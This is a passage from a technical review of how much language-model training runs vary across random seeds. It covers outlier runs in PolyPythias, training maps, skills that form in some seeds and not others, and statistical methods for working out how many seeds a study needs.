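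The overall average hides large differences between words. By the end of training, the models agree well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but they disagree more on rare words than they did before training. They also disagree more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words. An experimenter who wants to measure when a model learns rare names should therefore expect a larger spread between runs than the average.

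Fehlauer and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found broadly the same phases. MultiBERTs showed the later divergence and slow return, but the first two phases can't be checked because of the gap in its checkpoints before step 20,000.

### Two outliers in fifty runs

Van der Wal and colleagues counted a run as an outlier if its final accuracy on four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its model size. They found two outliers, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, which were also the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss).

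A two-standard-deviation rule works poorly with few seeds, because an extreme run increases the standard deviation it is measured against. Among n runs, none can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. With five runs the limit is 1.79, so the rule can never flag a run. Even with ten, two equally bad runs lie at most 1.9 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule misses both. Checking the loss curves for spikes avoids this problem.

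Two of the ten runs at 410M were outliers, which gives an estimated rate of 20 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 56 percent. The table shows how likely a study is to include at least one outlier.

| Seeds | At least one outlier, true rate 5% | At least one, true rate 20% | At least two, true rate 20% | Largest possible deviation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 49% | 10% | 1.15 |
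| 5 | 23% | 67% | 26% | 1.79 |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 62% | 2.85 |

If one of three seeds is an outlier, there are only two ordinary runs to compare it with. With ten seeds, a second outlier is likely to appear, and comparing the two helps show whether such runs fail in the same way.

Outliers can also affect studies that use a suite without checking for them. Fehlauer and colleagues used only seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 at every size to save compute. At 410M, seed 3 is one of the outliers, and it appears in four of the ten pairs they compared. Excluding it might have changed the curve for that size.

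### Training maps

A bad run can be identified from its final accuracy only after the team has paid for all of it, so Van der Wal and colleagues also examined the weights during training. They used a method from *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). At each checkpoint, the method computes 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. It then fits a hidden Markov model to the sequences of these statistics from many seeds.

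A hidden Markov model assumes a process is always in one of a few states that nobody observes directly. Each state tends to produce its own typical measurements and has fixed probabilities of leading to the others. Fitting the model means searching for the states and probabilities that best explain the observed sequences. A training map is a diagram of these states and the moves between them. It is a straight line if every seed passes through the same states in the same order, and it forks if some seeds take another route.

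Hu and colleagues trained models from 40 seeds on each of several small tasks. In one, a single-layer transformer learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Some runs learned this thousands of passes through the data earlier than others, and the map of training states had several routes of different lengths. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some successful runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it take longer to learn. By contrast, all 40 runs of a standard image classifier followed the same route.

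They then showed that this difference came from the training recipe, not the tasks. When they removed the stabilising batch normalisation and residual connections from the image classifier, its map forked into a fast route and a slow one. Runs reached the target accuracy after an average of 3,530 steps on the fast route and 7,260 on the slow one. When they added layer normalisation to the transformer and reduced its batch size, it learned about 30 times faster and the fork disappeared. A designer who changes the normalisation, batch size or learning rate therefore can't assume that the spread measured in a released suite still applies.

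In PolyPythias, 48 of the 50 runs moved through the same sequence of training states. The two outliers, both at 410M, entered one state too early, never made the usual move to the next, and later returned to a state they had already left. As they departed from the usual sequence, the variance of their weight matrices' singular values grew. These values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. The variance later collapsed as accuracy dropped sharply.

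Van der Wal and colleagues next tried to predict final accuracy from the maps. They counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each of five states and used the counts in a linear regression. At 410M, the regression explained 99 percent of the variation between seeds. Maps built from the 31M, 70M or 160M models did almost as well when applied to the 410M runs, but the 14M map failed.

These results depend largely on one run. On the standardised accuracy scale, the regression gives −2.80 for seed 4 and −0.57 for seed 3, while the other eight seeds lie between 0.29 and 0.49. Seed 4 alone accounts for about 80 percent of the variation, so almost any measure on which it stands out will look like an excellent predictor. The regression also has four free counts and only ten runs. It would explain 44 percent of the variation in pure noise on average, so the 41 percent at 70M and the 3 percent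 at 160M are not evidence of any prediction. Hu and colleagues found something similar with far more runs, where their regressions predicted learning time very well when the map forked and poorly or not at all when it didn't.

The outliers left the usual training path long before their accuracy dropped, but van der Wal and colleagues still needed at least 120,000 of each run's 143,000 steps for a reliable prediction. Stopping bad runs at that point would save at most 16 percent of their compute.

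The paper doesn't explain the delay, which probably comes from the method. The regression uses the total time spent in each state, and ordinary runs enter their last state only around step 100,000. Before then, those totals reveal almost nothing about how a run will end. A regression that used the order of the states might detect the early wrong turn sooner, but two such runs are too few to show how often a wrong turn leads to a bad result. The team also fitted the map to complete runs, so the early warning was visible only in retrospect.

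### Does the spread shrink with size?

Larger models' predictions tend to differ less between seeds, so a designer could measure the spread in small models and treat it as a rough upper limit for larger ones. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger models became more similar at a faster rate after step 2,000, while those of the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had begun. Their 410M sample included an outlier, but it should have made those models look less alike, so it probably didn't create the trend.

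Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how slowly this happens. They averaged the predictions of several seeds and calculated how much lower the loss of the combined prediction was than the average loss of the individual models. If all seeds agree, there is no gain. This measure of disagreement shrinks approximately as

disagreement ∝ N^(−γ), with γ between 0.08 and 0.20

where N is the number of parameters. A tenfold larger model therefore has 17 to 37 percent less disagreement. The measure behaves like a variance, so the corresponding standard deviation falls by only 9 to 21 percent. Halving the disagreement takes a model at least 32 times larger. Tokens that are hard to predict account for a growing share of what remains, which fits the finding about rare words.

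In some of the suites, the law mixes the effect of size with those of other factors. Delphi's larger models also trained on more text, from 1.2 billion tokens for the smallest to 160 billion for the largest. Pythia used the same amount of text at every size, but its learning rate changes throughout the run, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoid using its intermediate checkpoints to measure how disagreement develops. In their own small models, which finished each training length with a proper reduction of the learning rate, disagreement hardly changed with further training after an initial period. Some of the slow return to agreement in PolyPythias may therefore come from the falling learning rate rather than the amount of text.

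The evidence for benchmark scores is weaker. Van der Wal and colleagues list a higher variance at 410M (0.98) than at the smaller sizes (0.58 to 0.84), but they had already rescaled the accuracy on each task to have the same variance at every size. The reported variance therefore mainly measures whether seeds that do well on one task also do well on the others. It doesn't show whether raw accuracy varies more in larger models.

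*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared ordinary training with training that began on artificial strings of brackets, using three seeds at 3 billion parameters. The artificial strings produced a large gain in every seed on HellaSwag and another text-completion test. On BLiMP, a grammar test, their effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across seeds, while ordinary training alone varied by 1.6 points. That test therefore still required several seeds, even at this model size.

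Both outliers in PolyPythias are among the ten runs at 410M, the largest size. This suggests that stability gets worse with size, but two outliers placed at random among the fifty runs would share a size 18 percent of the time. The times at which models moved between states on the training map also varied much more at 410M than at 160M, even with the two outliers excluded. This is the closest published figure to a spread in timing, and its trend with size is the opposite of the one for predictions.

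A designer should therefore not reduce a spread measured in small models on the assumption that larger models will vary less. Measuring the structure to be studied at the nearest available size is safer. With PolyPythias at 410M, this involves dating the onset in all ten seeds and calculating the standard deviation of the dates with and without seeds 3 and 4. If the planned recipe differs in normalisation, batch size or learning rate, a few short runs of that recipe are a better guide than a released suite. Some structures don't form in every seed, so the standard deviation can't always be calculated for the full set.

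## When a structure forms in some seeds and not in others

A mean and standard deviation describe runs that scatter around one typical value. Some results are instead bimodal, meaning they fall into two groups, usually runs that succeeded and runs that failed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) gives an example from ordinary language-model training with eight seeds. Five runs finished with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The mean of all eight is about 22.8, worse than any of the five runs that converged.

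With fewer seeds, the split can go unnoticed. If three in eight runs fail on average, a team that trains only three will see no failures 24 percent of the time and will report a very small spread. A designer should therefore plot every seed as a separate point before calculating a standard deviation. If the points form two groups, it is more informative to report the success probability (the share of seeds in which the structure forms by the end of training) and the average result among the successes. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) reports its eight runs this way. Six escaped an early stall and averaged 0.83 on the test, and the paper treats the mean over all eight as a noisy summary.

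### Hundreds of seeds on addition and counting

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on two arithmetic tasks, varying the number of layers and the width of each layer separately. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds per size. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds per size. An addition run took up to six hours on one A100 and a counting run up to two. Together, the more than 5,000 runs would take at most about 24,500 GPU-hours, less than the single 6.9B Pythia run took.

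Zhao and colleagues first drew scaling curves in the usual way, with one run per size and the same seed number for all runs. Sharing a seed number doesn't make the runs comparable, because it produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes. Some curves rose steadily, while others stayed flat and then jumped.

They ranked the curves by two scores from earlier work on benchmarks. Both scores start with the difference between the best and worst accuracy. "Linearity" divides this difference by the root mean square of the changes between neighbouring sizes, and "breakthroughness" divides it by the root median square. One large jump raises the mean but hardly affects the median. For example, accuracies of 5, 10, 15, 90 and 95 percent give a breakthroughness of 18 and a linearity of 2.4, while a climb from 5 to 95 percent in equal steps over the same five sizes gives 4 on both.

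On the counting task, seed 93 had the highest breakthroughness and seed 205 the highest linearity, although both came from the same population of runs. At many sizes, the scores in that population formed a low cluster and a high cluster. A curve jumps when the run at one size comes from the low cluster and the run at the next size comes from the high one, and it looks smooth when both come from the same cluster.

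The average over all seeds combines the two clusters:

mean accuracy = P × (mean of successes) + (1 − P) × (mean of failures)

Suppose failed runs score 0 percent, successful ones score 90, and the probability of success, P, rises from 0.45 at one model size to 0.55 at the next. The mean rises from 40.5 to 49.5, but the mode, the most common result, jumps from 0 to 90. A single run is likely to land near the mode, so an experiment with one run per size tends to show the jump. Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' addition runs, the mode rose sharply at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20 percent accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually.

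The first successes, however, appeared abruptly. In the addition task, they came once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. In the counting task, one-layer models of every width failed on long sequences, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on. If 250 seeds all fail, the 95 percent upper limit on the success probability is 1.2 percent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that each task requires a minimum capacity, well below the size at which most runs succeed. A team that trained only one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum.

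Larger models can also look worse because fewer of their runs succeed. When Zhao and colleagues widened their four-layer counting models, the mean accuracy fell and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, and the mean fell only because fewer runs succeeded.

### Continuous scores and the dip test

Scoring each answer as either entirely right or wrong can produce a jump in the score even when a model improves smoothly. If an answer has 40 tokens and errors are independent, raising the accuracy per token from 90 to 99 percent raises the share of perfect answers from 1.5 to 67 percent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues have argued that many reported jumps in ability come from this kind of scoring.

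Zhao and colleagues checked whether this explained their two clusters. For each addition problem, they took the model's loss on the token it predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all problems. This score changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change, but the runs still formed two clusters at the same sizes as they had for accuracy. The result was less clear for counting, where even at the size with the clearest split, only 25 percent of the runs failed, and their losses formed a broad bump instead of a narrow second peak.

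Hartigan's dip test checks whether apparent clusters could be an accident of sampling. It measures the largest gap between the distribution of the results and the closest single-peaked distribution. The p-value is the probability that a single-peaked population would produce a gap at least that large. Zhao and colleagues obtained a p-value below 0.001 with 80 runs of a language model on exam questions.

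The dip test is much weaker with few runs. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), which trains an agent to operate a computer screen, about 40 percent of runs scored near 0.09 and 60 percent near 0.80, but the dip test with ten seeds gave p = 0.07. That study also varied the training data, and the seed explained at most a tenth of the variation. The bimodality coefficient is an alternative based on a distribution's skewness and the heaviness of its tails, and researchers take values above 0.555 as a sign of two groups. *Good things peak in pairs* points out that the coefficient doesn't allow a proper significance test, and recommends using both measures and inspecting a plot of the data. With ten seeds, the plot is the most useful of the three, and a dip-test p-value above 0.05 is not evidence that the runs form a single group.

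### Two rules for forming a question

In the addition and counting tasks, a failed run has not learned to handle longer problems. In question formation, the other task that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch, a run can fail by learning a different rule. The model has to turn a statement such as "The dog that can't swim does bark" into a question. English speakers move the main auxiliary verb and get "Does the dog that can't swim bark?" A model could instead learn to move the first auxiliary and produce "Can't the dog that swim does bark?" Both rules fit every question in the training data. The only hints are in other sentences that the model just has to repeat, some of which have a nested structure that favours the English rule.

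Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds for each setting. When 10 percent of the repeated sentences favoured the English rule, mean accuracy on new sentences jumped from near zero to about 80 percent, but some seeds scored 0 percent and others between 80 and 100. Even when all the repeated sentences favoured the English rule, some seeds still learned the other rule.

Results were more divided between seeds in larger models. With 90 percent of the sentences favouring the English rule, three-layer models clustered around 70 percent accuracy and applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models reached 100 percent, but some scored 0. If a fifth of the six-layer models scored 0 and the rest 100, their mean would be 80 and their standard deviation 40, although no run would score near 80. The standard deviation of the three-layer models would not have helped predict this spread.

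Sometimes all seeds succeed but use different mechanisms. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained a three-layer network in which three different induction circuits could solve the same task, and the one the network came to use depended on its initial weights. The paper identified that circuit by rebuilding the trained model with only one of the circuits at a time and choosing the version with the lowest loss. It did this for several thousand seeds in a few hours on eight GPUs. A study of when a particular circuit forms should therefore define success by a test for that circuit, because a test of the model's answers would not distinguish the three mechanisms.

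### Reinitialising part of a large model

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took two trained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the final attention layer and the output matrix with random weights. They trained all the weights further on mixtures of news text and questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, using 80 different reinitialisations for each mixture.

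When 5 percent of the mixture was MMLU, most of the 0.5B models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 percent, some still scored near zero while others reached at least 25 percent, the score for guessing among four options. Above 20 percent, all 80 scored around 25 percent or higher. The models therefore differed mainly in whether they had relearned the format. Among those trained on 5 percent MMLU, the loss formed separate clusters that all looked like failures when scored by accuracy. The general training loss, by contrast, had one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so similar training losses don't rule out a bimodal skill.

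With 10 percent MMLU in the training mixture, all the 1.5B models scored around or above the guessing level. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to size, but they also trained the larger models for five passes through the data and the smaller ones for two. The number of seeds is unclear, because the main text gives 80 per mixture while an appendix gives 20 for the 1.5B experiments across mixtures. If no seeds failed, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would be 3.7 percent with 80 seeds and 14 percent with 20.

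Reinitialising one layer also only partly substitutes for a fresh run, though it saves a great deal of compute. All 80 models inherited the same earlier layers, including any induction heads that had formed there. The experiment shows how the outcome varies when a model relearns its last layer, but not whether 80 models trained from scratch would split in the same way, or when a structure in an earlier layer would form.

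### Four skills in the PolyPythias runs

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same kind of variation in models trained from scratch. They used the ten seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes and tested four skills, each with a single prompt that has one correct next token. In the repetition task, the prompt gives a string of numbers and then repeats it without the last number, which the model has to supply. The other tasks are to complete a word that appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and identify an indirect object.

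A run succeeds if it gives the correct token the highest probability at the final checkpoint. Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to find the onset. They tested a checkpoint in the middle, discarded the half of training that couldn't contain the onset, and repeated this on the remaining half. This takes about eight tests per run instead of 154. They recorded the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it, so for most of training the estimate is within 500 steps of the true onset. The method works only if a model never loses the skill after acquiring it. Baherwani and colleagues report that none of their runs did, but some structures do disappear, such as the name-mover head in the 160M Pythia model, which formed early and later stopped working.

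All ten seeds learned the repetition task at 160M and 410M, but at smaller sizes some seeds never did. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. Among the runs that learned the task, the onset varied widely between seeds of the same size, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Averaging only the successful runs makes the small models look faster than they are, because it leaves out the slowest seeds. Survival methods avoid this by including runs that haven't reached an onset.

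Models learned indirect object identification less reliably. Baherwani and colleagues note that even at about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), models trained from most seeds often lack this skill. The 70M model in the original Pythia ladder could therefore have failed at this task because of its seed.

To find out what changes at the onset, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it. They ran the earlier model but gave one head the attention weights (how much it takes from each earlier token) that it would have in the later model. They did this for each head in turn and selected the 16 that most increased the probability of the correct token, leaving out heads that had only learned to attend more to the first token. Giving all 16 heads their later attention weights at once recovered most of the improvement. In the repetition task,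 one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy.

This is causal evidence that learning where to attend was the main obstacle between those two checkpoints. The measured effect is probably too large, because the experimenters chose the heads by how much they helped on the same prompt. The experiment also doesn't explain why one seed learns the pattern early and another never does. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one. In their experiments on artificial tasks, adding heads consistently lowered the final loss. If each head had a 5 percent chance of finding the pattern and one head were enough, the probability of success would rise smoothly from 34 percent with 8 heads to 56 percent with 16 and 81 percent with 32. The real process must be more complicated,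 since several heads contributed to each skill.

The main weakness of these results is that they rely on single prompts. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model can learn to answer different prompts for the same task at different times. When they tested copying on several prompts, they included only seeds that succeeded on all of them. Their table for the 410M models lists seven seeds, whereas all ten had passed on the single prompt, so the stricter criterion lowers the estimated success probability from 100 to 70 percent. Even within one model, the 16 most important heads for two prompts overlapped only partly, though much more than chance would predict. Experimenters should test a structure on many prompts and decide in advance how many a run has to pass.

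### Stable averages and unstable skills

Van der Wal and colleagues found the same fifty runs generally stable, but they mostly measured averages over many questions. An average can be stable even if the individual skills behind it are not, so their result need not conflict with these findings. Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 questions, each of which requires a separate skill that a model acquires with probability one half. The standard deviation of the total score across seeds would be only 1.6 percentage points, but two models would get the same result on a given question, both right or both wrong, only half the time. Real questions share skills, so actual scores vary more than this, but most of the differences between seeds still cancel out.

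The PolyPythias data fit this explanation, since total accuracy was similar across seeds while agreement on individual answers was only moderate. Seeds can also share a behavior but differ in accuracy. Seed 4 at 410M had by far the worst final accuracy of its group, but it was one of the seven seeds that copied correctly on every prompt. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar contrast among three seeds of a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, but their scores on logic problems were 56, 36 and 54 percent.

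Van der Wal and colleagues also inferred that core language functions emerge at a consistent stage of training across seeds, but they didn't measure when any circuit formed in each seed. Baherwani and colleagues tracked when individual skills emerged, and found that models learned to complete a repeated word early, even when small, while the onset of number repetition varied widely. A particular structure may therefore form unreliably even if the suite as a whole is stable, so a designer has to check for it in every available seed.

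### A size ladder with one run per size

Suppose a structure forms with probability 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 at four increasing model sizes. A team trains one model at each size and reports the threshold as the smallest size at which the structure forms. The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities of the individual successes and failures. For example, the chance of two failures followed by two successes is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.32.

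| What the team sees | Probability |
|---|---|
| Success at all four sizes | 8% |
| Success from the second size upwards | 32% |
| Success from the third size upwards | 32% |
| Success only at the largest size | 8% |
| A failure at a larger size than a success | 20% |

The team could report any of four thresholds, and none would be correct, because the probability of success rises gradually with model size. A second team repeating the experiment would report the same threshold only 31 percent of the time. One time in five, the team would see a larger model fail after a smaller one had succeeded, and might look for a reason why size does harm.

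Running several seeds at each size replaces the apparent threshold with an estimated probability that the structure forms at that size, but the estimates are imprecise when there are few seeds. Six successes out of ten give a 95 percent interval from 26 to 88 percent. With one failure in three, as in the Greek study, the interval for the failure rate runs from about 1 to 91 percent. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) found that some runs collapse when a small model learns from a larger one. It is careful to treat its three to six seeds per setting as showing that the collapse happens, but not how often.

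### Comparing success rates

A t-test on the average scores is a poor way to compare two model sizes when the results are bimodal. A simpler method is to count the successes at each size and use Fisher's exact test. The test takes the total number of successes as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly between the two sizes.

Suppose that five of ten seeds succeed at one size and all ten succeed at another. If size made no difference, the chance that all five failures among the twenty runs would occur at the first size is 252 / 15,504, or 1.6 percent. Doubling this to allow for a difference in either direction gives p = 0.03. If six seeds instead of five had succeeded at the first size, p would be 0.09, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold.

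Part of the difficulty is that Fisher's test is conservative. Two groups of ten can produce only a limited number of results, so only a few p-values are possible, as *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* shows by simulation. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* explains that fixing the total number of successes reduces the possibilities further. With ten seeds per size and a 5 percent threshold, the test's actual false positive rate never exceeds about 1.3 percent. In *A discussion on significance indices for contingency tables under small sample sizes*, it had the lowest power (the probability of detecting a real effect of a stated size) of the five tests compared.

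Boschloo's test is more powerful than Fisher's exact test and keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level without fixing the total number of successes. It gives p = 0.04 when six of ten seeds succeed at one size and all ten succeed at the other. A team should choose its test before training, because the choice can decide whether the result is significant. The table shows the power of both tests with ten seeds per size.

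| True success probabilities | Power, Fisher's test | Power, Boschloo's test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 13% | 25% |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 13% | 25% |
| 0.8 and 1.0 | 3% | 12% |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 64% | 81% |
| 0.5 and 1.0 | 62% | 83% |
| 0.2 and 1.0 | 99% | over 99% |

Ten seeds per size are therefore enough to detect large differences in success probability, but not the differences between most neighbouring sizes on this ladder. For 80 percent power with Fisher's test, a team would need 12 seeds per size to distinguish success probabilities of 0.5 and 1.0, and about 39 for 0.8 and 1.0.

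The same limits apply to experiments that change how a model is trained. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether training first on artificial data makes skills emerge earlier in a 160M-parameter model. They used four seeds for each method and warned that this gives limited statistical power. If they had compared success rates, Fisher's test could have reached significance only if all four seeds had succeeded with one method and none with the other.

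A claim about the whole ladder needs fewer runs. The Cochran–Armitage test uses the results from all sizes to check whether the success rate rises steadily with size. If five seeds at each of the four sizes give 1, 3, 4 and 5 successes, the test gives p of about 0.006, although no two neighbouring sizes differ significantly. The usual formula is only approximate with so few runs. A permutation test can replace it by shuffling the outcomes among the twenty runs many times and counting how often the shuffled data show a trend at least as strong.

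## Calculating how many seeds a claim about timing needs

When the structure forms with nearly every seed, a claim about timing is a claim about the average onset time. The number of runs needed depends on how much onset times vary between seeds and how small a shift the study has to detect. A designer can calculate this number before training, but only after deciding exactly what counts as an onset.

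### Fixing the onset criterion

Suppose a head's prefix-matching score rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in run A and between steps 500 and 4,500 in run B. With a threshold of 0.1, the onset is step 1,100 in A and step 900 in B. With a threshold of 0.5, it is step 1,500 in A and step 2,500 in B. The threshold therefore changes the onset steps, the gap between them and which run comes first.

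A team that chooses the threshold after seeing the results can pick the one that favours its claim. It is safer to choose it on a few pilot runs, leave those runs out of the final comparison, and report the result at a lower and a higher threshold as well. The criterion should also specify whether the threshold is a fixed score or a share of each run's final score, and how many consecutive checkpoints must meet it.

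The date a skill appears also depends on how its presence is defined. Baherwani and colleagues count a skill as present when the correct token is the model's most likely one, which can happen at a probability of 0.2 if every other token is less likely. Requiring a probability above 0.5 can never give an earlier date and will often give a later one.

The number of prompts also matters, because a model can start to answer different prompts for the same task at different times. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that a model may learn the procedure all at once but take longer to learn when to apply it. If the onsets for ten prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 steps, a team that requires success on all ten will report an onset about 1,500 steps later than a team that averages the ten onsets.

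### What the checkpoint spacing can resolve

The first successful checkpoint shows only that the onset happened at some point since the previous checkpoint. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and the team records the first successful one as the onset, its dates are 500 steps late on average. Recording the midpoint of the interval, as Baherwani and colleagues did, removes this bias but not the error in each date. If the onset is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval of width w, that error has a standard deviation of w/√12, which is 289 steps for an interval of 1,000.

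This error adds to the between-seed spread as a variance:

observed spread² = true spread² + 289²

If the true spread is 700 steps, the observed spread is 757, so a study needs 17 percent more seeds. If the true spread is 3,500 steps, it needs less than 1 percent more, so saving more checkpoints would hardly help.

The formula fails when the true spread is much smaller than the interval between checkpoints, because every seed can then fall in the same interval. Van der Wal and colleagues report such a case in their training maps, which divide each run into five states according to statistics of its weights. All ten 160M runs leave the first state at step 2,000, so the measured spread is zero. The true dates could still differ. If they were centred in the interval with a spread of 200 steps, all ten would fall inside it 88 percent of the time. With a spread of 300 steps, the chance would be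 37 percent, and it drops below 5 percent only when the spread exceeds about 440 steps. The learning-rate warm-up also ends near step 2,000 in every run, which may keep the dates close together.

Van der Wal and colleagues hope to connect these states with the formation of circuits, but caution that the early transitions may be too consistent across seeds to reveal a link. More frequent checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 3,000 would show how much of that consistency is real.

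### Why more measurements can't replace seeds

Suppose a team dates a skill separately on m prompts in each of n runs and averages everything. The variance of that average has two parts:

variance = (between-seed variance)/n + (within-run variance)/(n × m)

Adding prompts shrinks only the second part of the variance. The table gives the square root of this variance, the standard error, for a between-seed spread of 800 steps and a standard deviation of 1,000 steps between prompts within a run.

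| Runs | Prompts per run | Standard error of the average onset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 800 steps |
| 5 | 1 | 573 steps |
| 5 | 10 | 385 steps |
| 5 | 1,000 | 358 steps |
| 10 | 10 | 272 steps |

With five runs, going from 10 to 1,000 prompts reduces the standard error by 7 percent, while doubling the number of runs reduces it by 29 percent. Like extra prompts, more frequent checkpoints reduce only the within-run part of the variance.

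Sellam and colleagues trained five small classifiers on top of each of their 25 BERT models to decide which person a pronoun refers to. They then measured how closely each classifier's gender bias followed the actual share of women in each occupation. When they averaged this measure over each model's five classifiers, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.11 across the 25 pretraining seeds. When they instead drew random sets of five classifiers from the whole pool, ignoring the pretraining seeds, the standard deviation of the averages was only 0.05. Most of the variation therefore came from pretraining, and training more classifiers on each model would not average it out.

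They then trained 25 classifiers on each of several BERT models. The bias score was 0.37 for pretraining seed 0 and 0.57 for seed 1, a significant difference (p = 0.009). Both models came from the same recipe. If a team had changed the recipe for one of them, the same scores would have looked like an effect of the change.

### The formula for seeds per group

Consider two groups of n runs each, trained with different recipes. If both have the same spread, the standard error of the difference between their average onsets is spread × √(2/n). At the two-sided 5 percent level, an observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For that to happen 80 percent of the time, which is the usual target for statistical power, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives

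n = 2 × 2.80² × (spread/shift)² ≈ 15.7 × (spread/shift)²

Detecting a shift as large as the spread therefore takes about 16 seeds per group, and detecting a shift half as large takes about 63. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. With a between-seed spread of 5 percentage points, it calculates that detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per group, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

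The formula assumes that the team knows the spread exactly. In practice, the team estimates it from the same runs and uses a t-test, whose threshold is higher than 1.96 when there are few runs. Adding one seed per group approximates this correction well. If the two recipes might have different spreads, Welch's t-test is the better choice. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) recommends it for comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms.

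Testing many structures raises the number of seeds needed. If a team tests ten structures that the new recipe doesn't affect, each at the 5 percent level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 40 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent level by the number of tests. At 0.5 percent per test, the 15.7 in the formula becomes 26.6, so each group needs about 70 percent more seeds.

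### Worked example: the PolyPythias transitions

Van der Wal and colleagues list the average step, with a ± value, at which runs of each model size move from one state of the training map to the next. The second transition is a useful example because its spread differs so much between sizes. The table shows how many seeds per group a study would need to detect a 3,000-step shift, and the smallest shift it could detect with ten seeds per group.

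| Model size | Second transition (steps) | Seeds per group, simple formula | Seeds per group, t-test | Smallest shift with ten per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 22 | 23 | 4,600 |
| 31M | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 12 | 13 | 3,400 |
| 70M | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 17 | 18 | 4,100 |
| 160M | 18,000 ± 800 | 2 | 3 | 1,100 |
| 410M | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 1,014 | about 1,014 | 32,000 |

These counts depend on the ± being a standard deviation. The table in the paper doesn't define it, but according to the introduction, the team measures stability by the standard deviation. The ± also can't be a standard error. At 410M, the first transition comes at 18,000 ± 22,600 steps, averaged over eight seeds. If 22,600 were a standard error, the standard deviation would be √8 times as large, or 63,900. But every transition falls between steps 0 and 143,000, and eight values in that range with an average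 of 18,000 can't have a standard deviation above about 51,000.

The 410M row already leaves out the two outlier runs, seeds 3 and 4, but a single late run among the remaining eight could still produce the whole spread. For example, seven transitions at step 26,500 and one at step 94,700 have an average of 35,000 and a standard deviation of 24,100. The formula would then be unsuitable, because it assumes that transition steps are roughly normally distributed. A designer should plot the eight transition steps before concluding that the study needs a thousand seeds, which no realistic budget would cover. If one run is responsible for the spread, a rank-based test may need far fewer seeds, because it uses only the order of the transitions, not how late the last one is.

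The spread in timing also depends on which event is measured. In the same 14M runs, the four transitions have spreads of 700, 3,500, 2,200 and 2,700 steps, so detecting a shift of 3,000 steps takes 3, 23, 10 and 14 seeds per group, respectively. These are transitions in the weight statistics, and the formation of an induction head is a different event, so a study of induction heads should measure the spread in when they form.

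The table can help plan a comparison between two recipes at one size, but not a comparison between sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a separate set of five states for each size, so the second transition at 70M and the second at 160M may be different events. The average dates also follow no consistent trend with size. To compare sizes, a team could apply one map to runs of both sizes, as van der Wal and colleagues did when they used maps from small models to predict the final accuracy of the 410M runs.

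### How far to trust a pilot

If no released suite matches the planned recipe, the team has to estimate the spread from a pilot, a small set of runs trained before the main study. An estimate from three seeds is nearly useless. The required number of seeds grows with the square of the spread, so its 95 percent interval runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. In 22 percent of three-seed pilots, the estimated spread is less than half the true one, and the team will plan fewer than a quarter of the seeds it needs. Even with ten seeds, the estimate of 23 seeds per group for the 14M transition in the table could be anything from 12 to 73 because of uncertainty in the spread.

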